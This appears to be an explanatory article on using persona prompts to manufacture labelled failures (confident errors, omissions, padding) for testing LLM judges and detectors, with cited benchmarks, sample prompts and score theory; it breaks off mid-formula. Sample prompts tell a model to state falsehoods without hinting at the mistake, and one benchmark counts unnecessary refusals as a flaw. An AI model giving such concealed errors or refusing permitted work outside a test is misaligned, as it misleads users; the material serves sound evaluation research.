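# Persona Prompting to Produce Known Failures in Model Outputs for Labelled Evaluation Sets

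## What a manufactured failure is and why evaluators make them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce far more text than people can check by hand. Developers therefore use automatic checkers to look for faults in the output, and testing those checkers requires text whose faults are already known. One way to get such text is persona prompting, in which an evaluator gives a model a role with stated bad habits, such as a summariser who leaves out the main finding, and collects what it writes. The flawed text is a manufactured failure. Manufactured failures take little effort to produce and come with labels, but it is unclear how well a checker's score on them predicts its ability to catch failures that nobody asked for.

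Evaluators manufacture failures because confirmed examples can be slow to collect from ordinary outputs, as research on medical note-taking shows. "AI scribes" turn a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note, which may leave out something the patient said. The usual safeguard is a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measures whether such a model catches omissions, which requires notes with confirmed omissions. For *One note in three* (2026), a companion census of three commercial scribes, the same team ran twelve automated search passes over 565 notes and found 13,678 candidate errors. After a filter for importance and a review by two models instructed to refute whatever they could, 618 findings remained. Omissions appeared in 15.4% of the notes, or about 87.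 The number of confirmed errors also depended on the review instruction. When the team replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one on a sample of the candidates, the share that passed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

An evaluator wants to know a checker's sensitivity, the share of flawed outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs it flags. Small samples make these estimates imprecise. If a team has twenty confirmed omissions and the checker flags ten, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 30% to 70%, which is too wide to tell a useful checker from a poor one.

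Fox and colleagues considered using clinicians' own notes as the standard for completeness. They compared 98 notes from two public collections with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. So they listed the facts in each transcript, used the list to repair the clinician's note, and then introduced a known flaw into the repaired note. Of the 500 pairs in their benchmark, 298 match a sound note with a copy that lacks the main statement of one named fact.

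### Prompts, judges and labelled sets

A prompt is the text a model receives. In most products, it begins with standing instructions called the system prompt, where developers usually assign the model a role. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers using the company's Claude models, gives a one-sentence example that makes the model "a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python". Evaluators also use the system prompt for a persona prompt, which adds stated habits to the role. They write a deficient persona to elicit a flaw and a competent persona to elicit good work on the same task.

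A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs, like the second model in the scribe example. A detector is any system that decides whether an output contains a flaw, which includes judges, small trained classifiers and statistical measures of a model's uncertainty. Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A labelled evaluation set is a collection of tasks with finished outputs, each labelled as sound or flawed. More detailed sets also label the flaw's location and type.

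### Where flawed examples come from

Most work on such sets concerns hallucination, meaning fluent statements that the available evidence contradicts or fails to support. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of hallucination benchmarks, classifies them as natural, semi-natural or synthetic by provenance, meaning how the flawed content got into the set, regardless of how annotators later labelled it. The synthetic class also includes benchmarks that alter the evidence and leave the answer unchanged. Manufactured failures are the part of this class in which someone instructs a model to commit a flaw or to insert one into a finished text.

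Natural failures are errors a model makes when prompted to do a task well. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected 17,790 responses from six models, using prompts that simply asked them to answer questions, summarise news or describe businesses from supplied documents. Two annotators read each response and marked any passages that the documents contradicted or did not support. They found at least one such passage in 43.1% of the responses.

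PsiloQA, a question-answering benchmark introduced by Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues in *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), is semi-natural. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia passages, and 24 models answered them without seeing the passages. Nobody asked the models for mistakes, but withholding the passages made mistakes likely. The 2025 paper lists the answers as natural because its team used them unaltered. A year later, Belikova and Rykov, who both worked on PsiloQA, moved it to the semi-natural class. The later label seems better, because models answering from memory tend to make errors of recall, while models given the document tend to make errors in reading it, and a detector might handle the two quite differently.

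*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early example of manufactured failures. Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to "act as a hallucination answer generator" and gave it the question, the right answer and example false answers to imitate, one of which changes U.S. Highway 60 to U.S. Highway 70. This method produced 30,000 false answers, dialogue turns and summaries. The benchmark also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies, and human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of them. This part leans towards the semi-natural, because Li and colleagues chose the queries on which three sampled replies disagreed most. One benchmark can thus contain examples of more than one origin, and a single score averaged over all of them would be hard to interpret.

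### Confident errors, omissions and padding

Three flaws recur in the evidence on manufactured failures, and each requires a quite different check to determine whether an output has it.

A confident error is false content stated without hedging. To identify one, an evaluator needs a reference that shows the content is false and must also check the wording for qualifiers such as "possibly". Belikova and Rykov separate faithfulness to a supplied source from factuality, which is agreement with the world, and a sentence can have one without the other. The RAGTruth annotators marked statements as hallucinations when the documents did not contain them, and added an extra tag to those that might still be true. A true statement of that kind is unsupported but not an error, so a set of hallucinations may include statements that are not confident errors.

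An omission is the absence of needed content, and it is hard to decide what is needed. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission from a hospital summary as a sentence in the patient's record that is salient, meaning it belongs in the summary, but not covered, meaning its content doesn't appear there. Omissions are harder to check than false claims because they leave no text in the summary to examine, so the reader has to go back to the whole record. People also disagree about what is covered. Two clinicians who judged whether a summary reflected each of 300 source sentences reached a kappa of 0.647, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement on importance can be much lower. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of facts from consultations, kappa was 0.177; with a written rubric and a different pair of graders, it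 was 0.662. The ground truth for an omission is therefore a list of required facts that someone has drawn up and graded in advance.

Padding is length without information. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure it against a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient. If a response has L characters and the minimal answer has B, the excess is max(0, L − B). For a question whose minimal answer is "Paris", a reply of 205 characters has an excess of 200. Without the baseline, the measure would count necessary content as well as filler. The method works on their 304 prompts because all of them call for very short answers, and the team revised or removed any prompt on which reviewers could not agree about the minimum. Such agreement is unlikely for a long report, where the nearest thing to ground truth is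 a comparison of two versions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes 50 such "expansion pairs", each made up of an answer and a longer version generated to elaborate without adding factual content.

### The case for making failures to order

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of factual and altered samples in English and Chinese. They manufactured the errors because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different across models and expensive to annotate. Altering factual samples also lets evaluators record exactly which words changed, so they don't have to locate the error afterwards, and they can create new samples to replace any that leak into a model's training data.

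Other benchmarks support parts of this. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators correct captions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote for 1,000 images. The natural errors included only 8 about the type of scene and 1 about the camera work, too few to test anything. Inserting errors raised those counts to 86 and 92. An annotation company charged 12 yuan for a caption without errors and 17 yuan for one with errors. Among nature photographs, 26% of captions had errors, so each flawed caption cost about 51 yuan to obtain, most of it spent on reading captions without errors. For film posters, where 90% of captions had errors, each flawed caption cost about 18 yuan.

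Error rates also vary between models. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of 989 responses and the small open model Llama-2-7B in 510. A natural set may exclude the strongest models altogether. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests how well errors are detected when a model turns a written problem into a mathematical optimisation program, leaves GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of its natural collection because they would make too few errors on its 484 problems. Such a set describes the failures of weaker models, so an evaluator whose product runs on a stronger one has to extrapolate. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) adds that a detector may do well on one model's errors merely by fitting that model's quirks. It has people write the errors instead, but acknowledges that randomly sampled outputs do represent what a model produces, even though they contain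 very few examples of the rare types.

The argument is stronger for some flaws than for others. Hallucinations were common in RAGTruth's business descriptions, where 68.6% of responses had at least one, and in the film posters. But a flaw of a particular type and severity is scarce in a good model's output. Evaluators can also get labelled errors cheaply without manufacturing them. Rykov and colleagues paid an estimated $535 for GPT-4o to label PsiloQA, while they roughly estimate that human labelling of RAGTruth's much smaller question-answering part cost $3,000. The saving came from replacing human annotators, and the errors were still the models' own. The strongest remaining reason to manufacture failures is control. An evaluator can decide which flaw appears, how often and how badly, and can keep a sound version of the same text for comparison.

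One objection to manufactured failures is that they show a model's stereotype of failure. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that text written under an instruction to be false carries traces of the instruction, so a detector's score reflects both those traces and the falsehood. Niu and colleagues had already warned that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones, and *Fact over Fiction* (2026) recounts a similar objection by Guerreiro and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that synthetic errors in machine translation are fundamentally unlike real ones. Human labelling does not remove the problem. *TADDLE* (2026), a study of poor peer reviews written by language models, used nine persona prompts to produce a range of defects and had experts label the results. It describes the personas as "a coverage mechanism rather than a realistic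 model" of how people use AI for reviewing, and acknowledges that traces of the personas may have influenced the experts' labels.

### Four questions about validity

Whether a manufactured set can be trusted depends on four questions, and a set can do well on one and badly on another.

A prompt supplies only an intended label. A verified label requires a person or an independent check to find the flaw in the finished text. Label fidelity is the share of outputs that contain the intended flaw, and it can be low even for simple edits. Fox and colleagues' review panel accepted 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact from a clinical note. Most of the others failed because the note still stated the fact elsewhere or no longer read naturally.

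The ideal is a matched pair, two outputs for the same task that differ only in the chosen flaw. A model told to be careless about facts may also write shorter sentences or take on a breezier tone, and a detector can then score well by picking up on those differences instead of the error. Marín had a person write false answers from memory and kept each within 20% of the length of its correct counterpart, which makes length less useful as a shortcut but doesn't control for other differences, such as tone.

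A manufactured failure may not resemble natural ones. For example, a false highway number may be present and isolated and still be a mistake that no current model would make when given the source.

The question of transfer is whether a score on manufactured failures predicts anything about natural ones, and good answers to the other three questions do not settle it. Qiu and colleagues accept that constructed hallucinations may differ from natural ones, but reply that HaluCheck scores correlate strongly with the detection of natural hallucinations across fourteen models. Such a correlation helps a team choose between judges, but it does not show what share of natural failures the chosen judge will miss.

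## How prompts are written to produce a chosen flaw

An evaluator needs outputs that contain a particular flaw but are otherwise sound, and a record of whether each output actually has the flaw. Teams that build benchmarks mostly work in the same order. They define the flaws, write prompts for bad and good work on the same task, generate outputs, discard the unusable ones and check the rest.

### From a list of flaws to a stored label

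*TADDLE*, the benchmark of poor peer reviews, starts from a published catalogue of 23 defects. Its team merged overlapping types and dropped formal faults, such as misspellings, that a simple rule can catch. They also dropped defects that language models rarely produce, which brings the set a little closer to natural failures. Six categories remained, including information errors, in which the reviewer misreads the paper, and unsubstantiated claims.

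In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test judges on pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about a document. They chose seven failures that a capable assistant might plausibly commit and that a reader could miss at a glance. They merged or dropped overlapping types because a judge has to name the type of failure as well as the worse conversation, and overlap would have given some questions two right answers.

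The evaluator then writes a deficient persona and a competent persona that put the model in the same situation. One RankJudge failure is a made-up answer to a question the document doesn't answer. The user asks such a question in the sound conversation too, but the assistant admits that the answer isn't in the document. If only the flawed conversation contained an unanswerable question, a judge could identify it without reading the assistant's answer. The competent persona also needs restraint, because a model told to display a virtue may overdo it. Tang and colleagues tell the model to aim for "ordinary high quality", not "a demonstration of the virtue".

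OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first plans each flawed conversation, naming the turn in which the flaw will appear, and then writes it. The choice of generator affects how the judges rank. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges on the conversations it had written. When the team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges barely changed. Evaluators ranking judges should therefore exclude the generator or use several.

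Filtering removes outputs that cannot serve as examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses personas that hold false beliefs, and its filter accepts a pair of answers only if the ordinary answer entails the truth and the persona's answer entails the opposite. It rejects persona answers that reach the true conclusion in the persona's voice, are conditional, or hedge with phrases such as "according to". This keeps the labels clean, but the set then covers only unhedged falsehoods, and hedged errors may be harder to detect. TADDLE used a different filter on extra reviews for training its detector, keeping a review only if an early version of the detector agreed with the persona, which left 2,705 reviews. This removes many wrong labels but favours flaws that the detector can already recognise.

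In RankJudge, GPT-5.5 checked the plans, then checked that each flaw appeared only in the planned turn, and finally compared the factual claims in all other turns with the document. Of 1,200 pairs, 1,194 passed the plan check, 1,031 the flaw check and 821 the fact check. The hardest flaw to produce was the disorganised answer, which gives correct information in a muddled order. The flaw check rejected 130 of 174 such pairs, mostly because the supposedly muddled answer was still clear. Muddling the answer more risked losing or distorting a fact, which is a different flaw.

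Tang and colleagues then dropped 118 pairs on which every judge gave the same verdict, 17 that people had found faulty or ambiguous in a sample of 120, and the hardest 5% of the rest. The final 652 pairs include 140 unnecessary refusals and only 30 disorganised answers, so the mix depends heavily on which flaws the generator could produce and the verifier accepted. Using the same model as generator and verifier is a weakness. So is showing the verifier the intended label, which makes checking easier but may bias it towards agreeing.

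An output that fails verification can still be useful. Tang and colleagues discard such outputs, whereas TADDLE's experts labelled every review from its text, so a review by a deficient persona could be labelled sound. Keeping these outputs requires separate fields for the intended and verified labels. With both, anyone can calculate label fidelity and check whether a detector's score depends on which labels are used.

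Intended labels are much less informative on their own. TADDLE had no expert labels for four further sets of about 900 reviews each, and measured how much more often a detector flagged reviews by deficient personas than reviews by competent ones. Its own detector had the largest difference on every set, with a maximum of 0.453. It is hard to say how good 0.453 is, because even a perfect detector would score below 1 if some deficient personas had written sound reviews.

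### The parts of a persona prompt

TADDLE puts the rules that apply to every reviewer in a shared system prompt and adds one persona description to the message that supplies the paper.

The system prompt opens with a role, "You are a reviewer for top-tier Machine Learning conferences", which sets the vocabulary, the level of detail and the kind of document. Without it, a model told to misread a paper might write a list of misreadings instead of a review that contains them.

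The persona description gives the model a habit that produces the chosen flaw. TADDLE summarises the information-error persona as "you tend to misread figure trends and reverse relationships between variables". The full description gives other options, such as ignoring a term in a formula, misstating how the data were split, or complaining that the paper lacks an analysis that is in its appendix. A reader can check each of these errors against the paper. A vaguer instruction to review badly would not specify which flaw to produce. The TADDLE team expected that some categories would hardly appear without personas.

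Another rule requires at least one point in the review to show the habit. Models tend to revert to doing the task well, so without a minimum many reviews by deficient personas would contain no flaw. But the rule sets no maximum, and it conflicts with a reminder at the end of the message containing the paper, which says that "each" comment must fit the habit. A model that follows the reminder will fill the review with misreadings, and such a review is easier to catch than one with a single mistake among several fair criticisms. The prompt also allows only one negative characteristic per reviewer, although the experts still found several defects in many reviews.

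The prompt forbids the model from disclosing its habit and gives "I have incomplete information" as an example of what to avoid. Without this ban, a model may announce or apologise for the flaw, and a detector could score well by finding the announcement or apology rather than the flaw itself. Tang and colleagues similarly ban phrases such as "stepping outside the scope for a moment". This kind of ban stops open admissions, but not the subtler traces of the instruction that Marín describes.

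Every review contains a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, with at most four points in each section, followed by four numerical scores. This fixed format lets a program process the reviews automatically and prevents a detector from separating sound reviews from flawed ones by their layout. Even flawed reviews must begin with one or two genuine strengths, and every criticism must be specific enough for an annotator to check.

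The prompt requires reviewers with a negative characteristic to give "a relatively lower score" and to keep the score consistent with their comments. Deficient personas are therefore likely to write harsher reviews, whatever their flaw. A detector could then rely on harshness instead of the flaw itself, and it would miss a review that misreads a paper in the author's favour. The prompt would be better without this rule, since a reviewer can misread a figure and still give a high score.

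The competent personas are also only loosely matched to the deficient ones. The appendix gives a sound counterpart for each of the six flaws, but the study describes only three competent personas, which combine several virtues. A hostile reviewer and a "professional and impartial" one therefore differ in more than tone.

### Showing the model examples

Example answers show the model how large an error should be and what form it should take, which a description of the flaw leaves open. HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark of deliberately generated hallucinations, used a two-stage method that relied heavily on such examples.

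In the sampling stage, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a statement of the task, a description of a hallucination pattern, and examples of it. For question answering, the four patterns were contradicting the supplied knowledge, misunderstanding the question, being too general or too specific, and drawing a conclusion that the knowledge did not support. The false answer could have only "about 5 more words" than the right one. ChatGPT produced one candidate after receiving the whole instruction at once and another after receiving it piece by piece in a conversation.

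In the filtering stage, ChatGPT was instead told to act as an "answer judge" and choose the correct answer. The examples in this prompt paired a right answer with a false one, but the actual case contained the two false candidates. ChatGPT therefore chose whichever looked more like a correct answer, and that one went into the benchmark. One question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false answer is "Labour Party", which is a plausible mistake, unlike a random party name.

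Neither stage of the filter checks that the chosen answer is false. If one candidate were correct, the filter would tend to select it, and the benchmark would record it as a hallucination. The pattern of answering too generally makes this more likely, because a general answer can be true. The word allowance also lets false answers be longer than right ones, so length could become a shortcut for telling them apart.

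Selection by ChatGPT also affects the scores. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recognise hallucinations in the question-answering part, it was right 62.59% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. They found it notable that ChatGPT did so badly on text it had written, but the score is low partly because ChatGPT had also selected that text as the most convincing of the candidates. Anthropic's Claude 2, which had no part in the selection, reached 69.78%.

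Examples also narrow the range of flaws. If an example replaces one highway number with another, the model is likely to produce more replaced numbers and names. This helps when the evaluator wants a uniform set of small factual errors, but it is a drawback when the set should cover whatever a model might get wrong.

### Asking for a style that causes errors

Some instructions can produce flaws without asking for them. An evaluator can tell a model to be brief, to be exhaustive or never to hedge, and then check the output for flaws that result. These failures are semi-natural because the model's task is still to answer well.

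Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, published the best-known result of this kind. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) reported that instructions to be concise made most of the tested models less resistant to misinformation, by up to 20%. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The team wrote questions from material that included satirical websites and misleading forum posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections, and one model replied by describing a secret agreement between France and Italy. The team compared neutral system prompts with concise ones such as "Answer the question briefly", using several wordings of each, and three language models voted on every answer. The difference was statistically significant for 11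 of the 17 models.

Dora's explanation is that rejecting a false premise takes more words than going along with it. This is plausible, but the experiment varied only the instruction and did not test the explanation. If the explanation is right, asking for brevity should do much less harm when a question has no false premise. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) found that the newest flagship models were no better on factuality than those from 18 months earlier, but it gives no new result for brevity.

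An evaluator cannot assume that a request for brevity will produce errors, because on some questions brevity can improve accuracy. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 standard benchmark problems and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. When he limited the length of the answers to those problems, the large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from the selection, since the large models had done badly on these problems and almost any change of prompt could improve on that.

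A reminder to be concise may be a better way to produce omissions. In *BenchOverflow* (2026), such a reminder moved answers from fully correct to partly correct for several models, with few becoming non-answers. The models seem to have cut supporting detail and kept the main point. This is similar to the omissions an evaluator would want to test, if the missing detail was on the list of required facts.

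Explicit demands for length had the opposite effect in the same study, and answers often reached the limit of 5,000 tokens (word fragments). But an instruction to be exhaustive may well add useful facts, which are not padding. Evaluators might not need to prompt for padding at all. Borisov and colleagues found that some models answered simple factual questions with almost no excess text but wrote far too much in reply to vague messages, without being told to.

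An instruction never to hedge is the least reliable of the three as a source of errors, because it removes qualifiers from right answers as well as wrong ones. An evaluator who labels all the results "confident errors" because of the prompt will mislabel every correct answer.

Style instructions have a clear advantage over personas in that they produce the kind of errors real users may see, since developers often ask for short answers to save time and money. However, the prompt records only the conditions under which the model wrote, so someone has to find and label any flaws afterwards.

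### Editing, weaker models and withheld information

Three other methods produce flawed text without a deficient persona, and each gives up something different.

Editing a flaw into a good answer offers the most control. For HaluCheck, Qiu and colleagues told models to change chosen passages in factual texts. They first measured where language models tend to make errors and found high rates in numbers and dates. They defined three kinds of edit, which were giving one thing the attributes of another, changing a number, and inventing a detail. Each edit could be obvious, moderate or subtle. Several other models scored the results, and only edits that more than one model scored highly stayed in the set.

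Edited text is usually fluent because most of it is the original, but the edit can clash with the text around it, as Fox and colleagues found when they tried to delete facts from clinical notes. A realistic error may also affect what comes after it. A model that gets a date wrong in its first sentence may build the rest of the answer on that date, while an edited text is often correct again in the next sentence.

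Tang and colleagues object to editing for another reason. If the error is the only change, a judge comparing two texts can look for the difference instead of assessing their quality. To avoid this, they generate the two conversations separately. Their objection is sound for judges that see both texts, but it hardly applies to judges that see one at a time. Separately generated conversations also differ in their questions and wording, so a judge may prefer one for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Editing seems the better choice for measuring sensitivity to a single error.

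Using a weaker model is simple and produces errors that are natural, at least for that model. The evaluator treats the strong model's answer as sound and the weak model's as flawed, but in Hakim's results the large models did better on only 48.1% of problems. On 17.3% every model succeeded, so there was no flaw to find, and on 7.7% the small models did better. Answers from two models can also differ in length and style. On the problems where small models did better, the large ones wrote 202 tokens on average and the small ones 127, so a judge that prefers longer answers would have favoured the large models regardless of content. The method may also be becoming less useful, since *Phare LLM benchmark V2* reports that smaller models are catching up in accuracy.

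Withholding information lies between the two and produces what Belikova and Rykov classify as semi-natural failures. The evaluator chooses what to withhold but cannot control whether the model guesses, declines or asks for it. In one Phare test, a model had to call a software tool that required a first name, a surname and an age, but the user's request left out the age. Leaving out a value reduced accuracy more than any other change Le Jeune and colleagues made to such requests, because models tended to invent the missing value.

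The resulting text is as fluent as the model's other output. How realistic it is depends on whether the same information is missing in practice. Users do forget to give their age, but an assistant that always receives the relevant document will seldom have to answer from memory. Withholding could also produce omissions. If an evaluator removes one statement from a transcript, a model will write a smooth note without it, and the full transcript shows what is missing. But the model never saw the statement, so the note does not show which facts a model leaves out when it has the full transcript.

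A persona prompt gives more control than using a weaker model or withholding information, because it names the flaw. The output is also more coherent than text edited to add a flaw, because the model writes the flaw and the surrounding text together. The weakness of persona prompts is realism, since the model has been told to fail. The model may also switch to the right answer halfway through.

### A worked example

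An invented case shows how the pieces fit together. A reader asks what happens during a total lunar eclipse, why there isn't one every month, and whether watching it requires eye protection. The reference answer has six required points:

1. The Earth comes between the Sun and the Moon, and its shadow covers the Moon.
2. This can happen only at full moon.
3. The Moon's orbit lies at an angle of about 5 degrees to the Earth's.
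4. At most full moons, the Moon therefore passes above or below the shadow.
5. The Moon looks red because the Earth's atmosphere bends some sunlight, mostly red, into the shadow.
6. It is safe to watch without eye protection.

Every prompt includes the question, the six points and a request for one paragraph of plain prose. The competent persona adds:

> You are a science writer answering a reader's question. Make each of the six points once, accurately and plainly.

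The sound answer reads:

> In a total lunar eclipse, the Earth comes between the Sun and the Moon, and its shadow covers the whole Moon. This can happen only at full moon. The Moon's orbit is tilted about 5 degrees from the Earth's, so at most full moons the Moon passes above or below the shadow. During the eclipse the Moon looks red, because the Earth's atmosphere bends some sunlight, mostly red, into the shadow. You can watch it safely without eye protection.

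The flawed versions here keep the same wording wherever possible so that the flaw is easy to see. In practice, a model would word each version differently.

The prompt for the confident error is:

> You are a science writer who confuses lunar and solar eclipses when giving safety advice. Make points 1 to 5 accurately. Get point 6 wrong, state it as fact and do not hint at the mistake.

The answer keeps the first four sentences and ends with "You need certified eclipse glasses to watch it safely." This advice is right for the partial phases of a solar eclipse, so a person or a model might really make this mistake.

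For the omission, the prompt is:

> You are a science writer who describes what happens but skips the cause. Make every point accurately except point 3, which you should leave out without mentioning that anything is missing.

The third sentence becomes: "At most full moons, the Moon passes above or below the shadow." Everything else stays the same.

The prompt for padding is:

> You are a science writer who likes to fill space. Make all six points accurately, and add sentences that repeat them or say nothing. Add no new facts, and do not comment on the length.

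The answer now opens with "A total lunar eclipse is a remarkable event, and many people wonder how it works." It then gives the sound answer in full and ends with "In short, the Earth's shadow covers the Moon, this happens only at full moon, and you do not need to protect your eyes."

A reader who has not seen the prompts then checks each answer against the six points, and the evaluator stores the result beside the intended label.

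| Version | Intended label | Required points found | False claims | Words | Verified label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No flaw | All six | 0 | 82 | No flaw |
| Confident error | Error in point 6 | 1 to 5; point 6 contradicted | 1, without hedging | 83 | Confident error |
| Omission | Point 3 missing | 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 | 0 | 67 | Omission |
| Padding | Text without information | All six | 0 | 120 | Padding, 38 words |

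Even in this small case, the flaws are hard to isolate. The confident error replaces a required point, so a judge that only counts required points could report it as an omission. To prevent this, the record marks point 6 as contradicted. The omission makes the answer 15 words shorter, so a judge might mark it down for being short without noticing what is missing. The evaluator could restore the length only by adding padding or new facts.

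The verified label also depends on how strictly the reader applies the list. Someone might argue that a Moon passing above or below the shadow already implies an angled orbit, which would make the omission version nearly sound. The evaluator should decide before the check whether an implied point counts. Suppose the model had disobeyed the prompt and written that the Moon misses the shadow "because its path is at a slight angle". If the point counts without the figure of 5 degrees, the intended label would be an omission and the verified label would be no flaw. The answer could then stay in the set as a sound example, but it would count against the prompt's label fidelity.

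## Theory: what a score on manufactured failures can show

A detector's score on a labelled set is an average over the items in that set. It predicts performance on other outputs only if the labels are right and the other outputs contain similar flaws in similar proportions. Elementary probability shows how far off the prediction can be when one of these conditions fails.

### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark

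Belikova and Rykov write the score of a detector d on a benchmark B as

S(d; B) = 𝔼[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)], where ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E)).

Each item in the benchmark has an input x, an output y, evidence E for checking y, and a label ℓ, such as "sound" or "flawed". The detector d receives x, y and E. Its answer may not have the same form as the label, so Π converts it into a predicted label ℓ̂, for instance by turning a score of 0.7 into "flawed" because it exceeds a threshold of 0.5. The metric μ compares ℓ̂ with ℓ. If the score is accuracy, μ is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. 𝔼 averages μ over D, the distribution of items in the benchmark.

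B stands for six choices: the distribution D, the provenance p, the granularity g (whether a label applies to a whole response, a claim or a passage), the set of possible labels 𝓛, the annotation rule λ that assigns them, and the metric μ. With manufactured failures, D depends on the prompt and the generator. If nobody checks the outputs, the prompt also replaces λ, since it alone determines the label.

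The formula does not refer to the outputs that the detector will process in use. To predict its score on those outputs, an evaluator needs a reason to think that a benchmark of natural failures would give a similar result. Even modest changes to B can change the score. In one of Belikova and Rykov's examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations mark characters, words, entities or sentences and on which metric is used with them.

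Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are both scores of this kind. Sensitivity, s, is an average over the flawed items, and the false-alarm rate, a, is an average over the sound ones. The examples below use a detector with s = 0.90 and a = 0.10.

### Wrong labels

Suppose an evaluator prompts a model for 1,000 flawed outputs and labels them all "flawed" without reading them. If label fidelity, f, is 0.88, then 880 outputs contain the flaw and 120 do not. The detector flags 792 of the 880 and 12 of the 120, which makes 804 in total, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.804. In general,

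measured sensitivity = f·s + (1 − f)·a.

The detector seems to miss 196 flaws, but 108 of those outputs are sound, and it was right not to flag them. Lower fidelity distorts the score much more. In RankJudge, only about a quarter of the attempts at a disorganised answer passed the flaw check. If an evaluator had kept every attempt, the same detector would appear to catch 30% of the flaws.

Wrong labels can also make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose a second detector has s = 0.88 and a = 0.30, both worse than the first detector's values. At f = 0.88, its measured sensitivity is 0.810, compared with 0.804 for the first, because it raises more false alarms on mislabelled outputs and these count as successes.

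An evaluator who knows f and a can solve the equation for s, and can estimate f by reading a random sample of the outputs. But the equation assumes that the detector flags failed attempts at the same rate as other sound outputs. A model that was told to make an error and didn't may have written something odd instead, such as a heavily hedged answer, which the detector may flag more often than ordinary text. Checking every output and using the verified labels is safer.

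Natural failures can have wrong labels too, and the problem gets worse when failures are rare. If 100 of 1,000 ordinary outputs are flawed, a labeller that recognises 90% of the flawed ones but wrongly marks 5% of the sound ones will label 90 flawed and 45 sound outputs as "flawed". That makes f only 0.67 and lowers the detector's measured sensitivity to 0.63. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) studied this effect in evaluations of diagnostic models. With a labeller of this quality and a disease prevalence of 10%, the error in a model's estimated sensitivity reached 0.37. A carelessly labelled natural set can therefore be more misleading than a manufactured set with a fidelity of 0.88.

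### The wrong mix of flaws

Detectors find some flaws more easily than others, so overall sensitivity is a weighted sum:

s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where each w is a flaw type's share of all the failures and each s is the detector's sensitivity to that type. The designer of a manufactured set chooses the weights, often making them equal so that every type has enough examples.

In practice, a judge's sensitivity can differ enough between failure types for this choice to matter. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) injected four types of failure into synthetic training data and measured how many a judge caught. The table combines its results for one judge and one generator with three invented mixes.

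| Type of failure | Judge's sensitivity | Balanced set | Mostly poor instructions | Mostly contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the source | 89.9% | 25% | 10% | 70% |
| Relies on the model's memory | 78.4% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Belongs to the wrong domain | 85.4% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Poor instruction | 28.1% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| **Overall sensitivity** | | **70.5%** | **45.0%** | **82.1%** |

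The balanced set gives 70.5%, which would be far too high an estimate for a product whose failures are mostly poor instructions and too low for one whose failures are mostly contradictions.

Filtering can also change the mix of error types, as it did in RankJudge. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that models inserted into scientific papers, one filtering step removed nearly all the errors in implementation.

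Natural-looking tests have the same problem if someone selects the cases. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined the automated check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. Their test conversations included many cancellations, dietary restrictions and conflicting time slots, which tend to produce errors spanning several turns. The check was weakest on such errors, so Zhang, Wang and Lei expect it to catch a larger share of errors in ordinary traffic.

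An evaluator can correct for the mix by reading a sample of natural outputs, estimating how common each type is, and using those frequencies to weight the sensitivities from the manufactured set. This works only if the manufactured examples of each type are as hard to detect as the natural ones. Detection rates can vary widely within a type. The judge in the table caught 89.9% of contradictions when the generator had 8 billion parameters, but 29.5% when it had 1.7 billion. That gap of 60 percentage points is wider than the gap between any two mixes in the table. Finer categories might narrow it, but would leave fewer examples in each.

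### The wrong share of failures

Manufactured sets often contain as many flawed outputs as sound ones, while in use failures may be rare. Prevalence, q, is the share of outputs that are flawed, and it determines how often a flag is right:

share of flags that are right = q·s / (q·s + (1 − q)·a).

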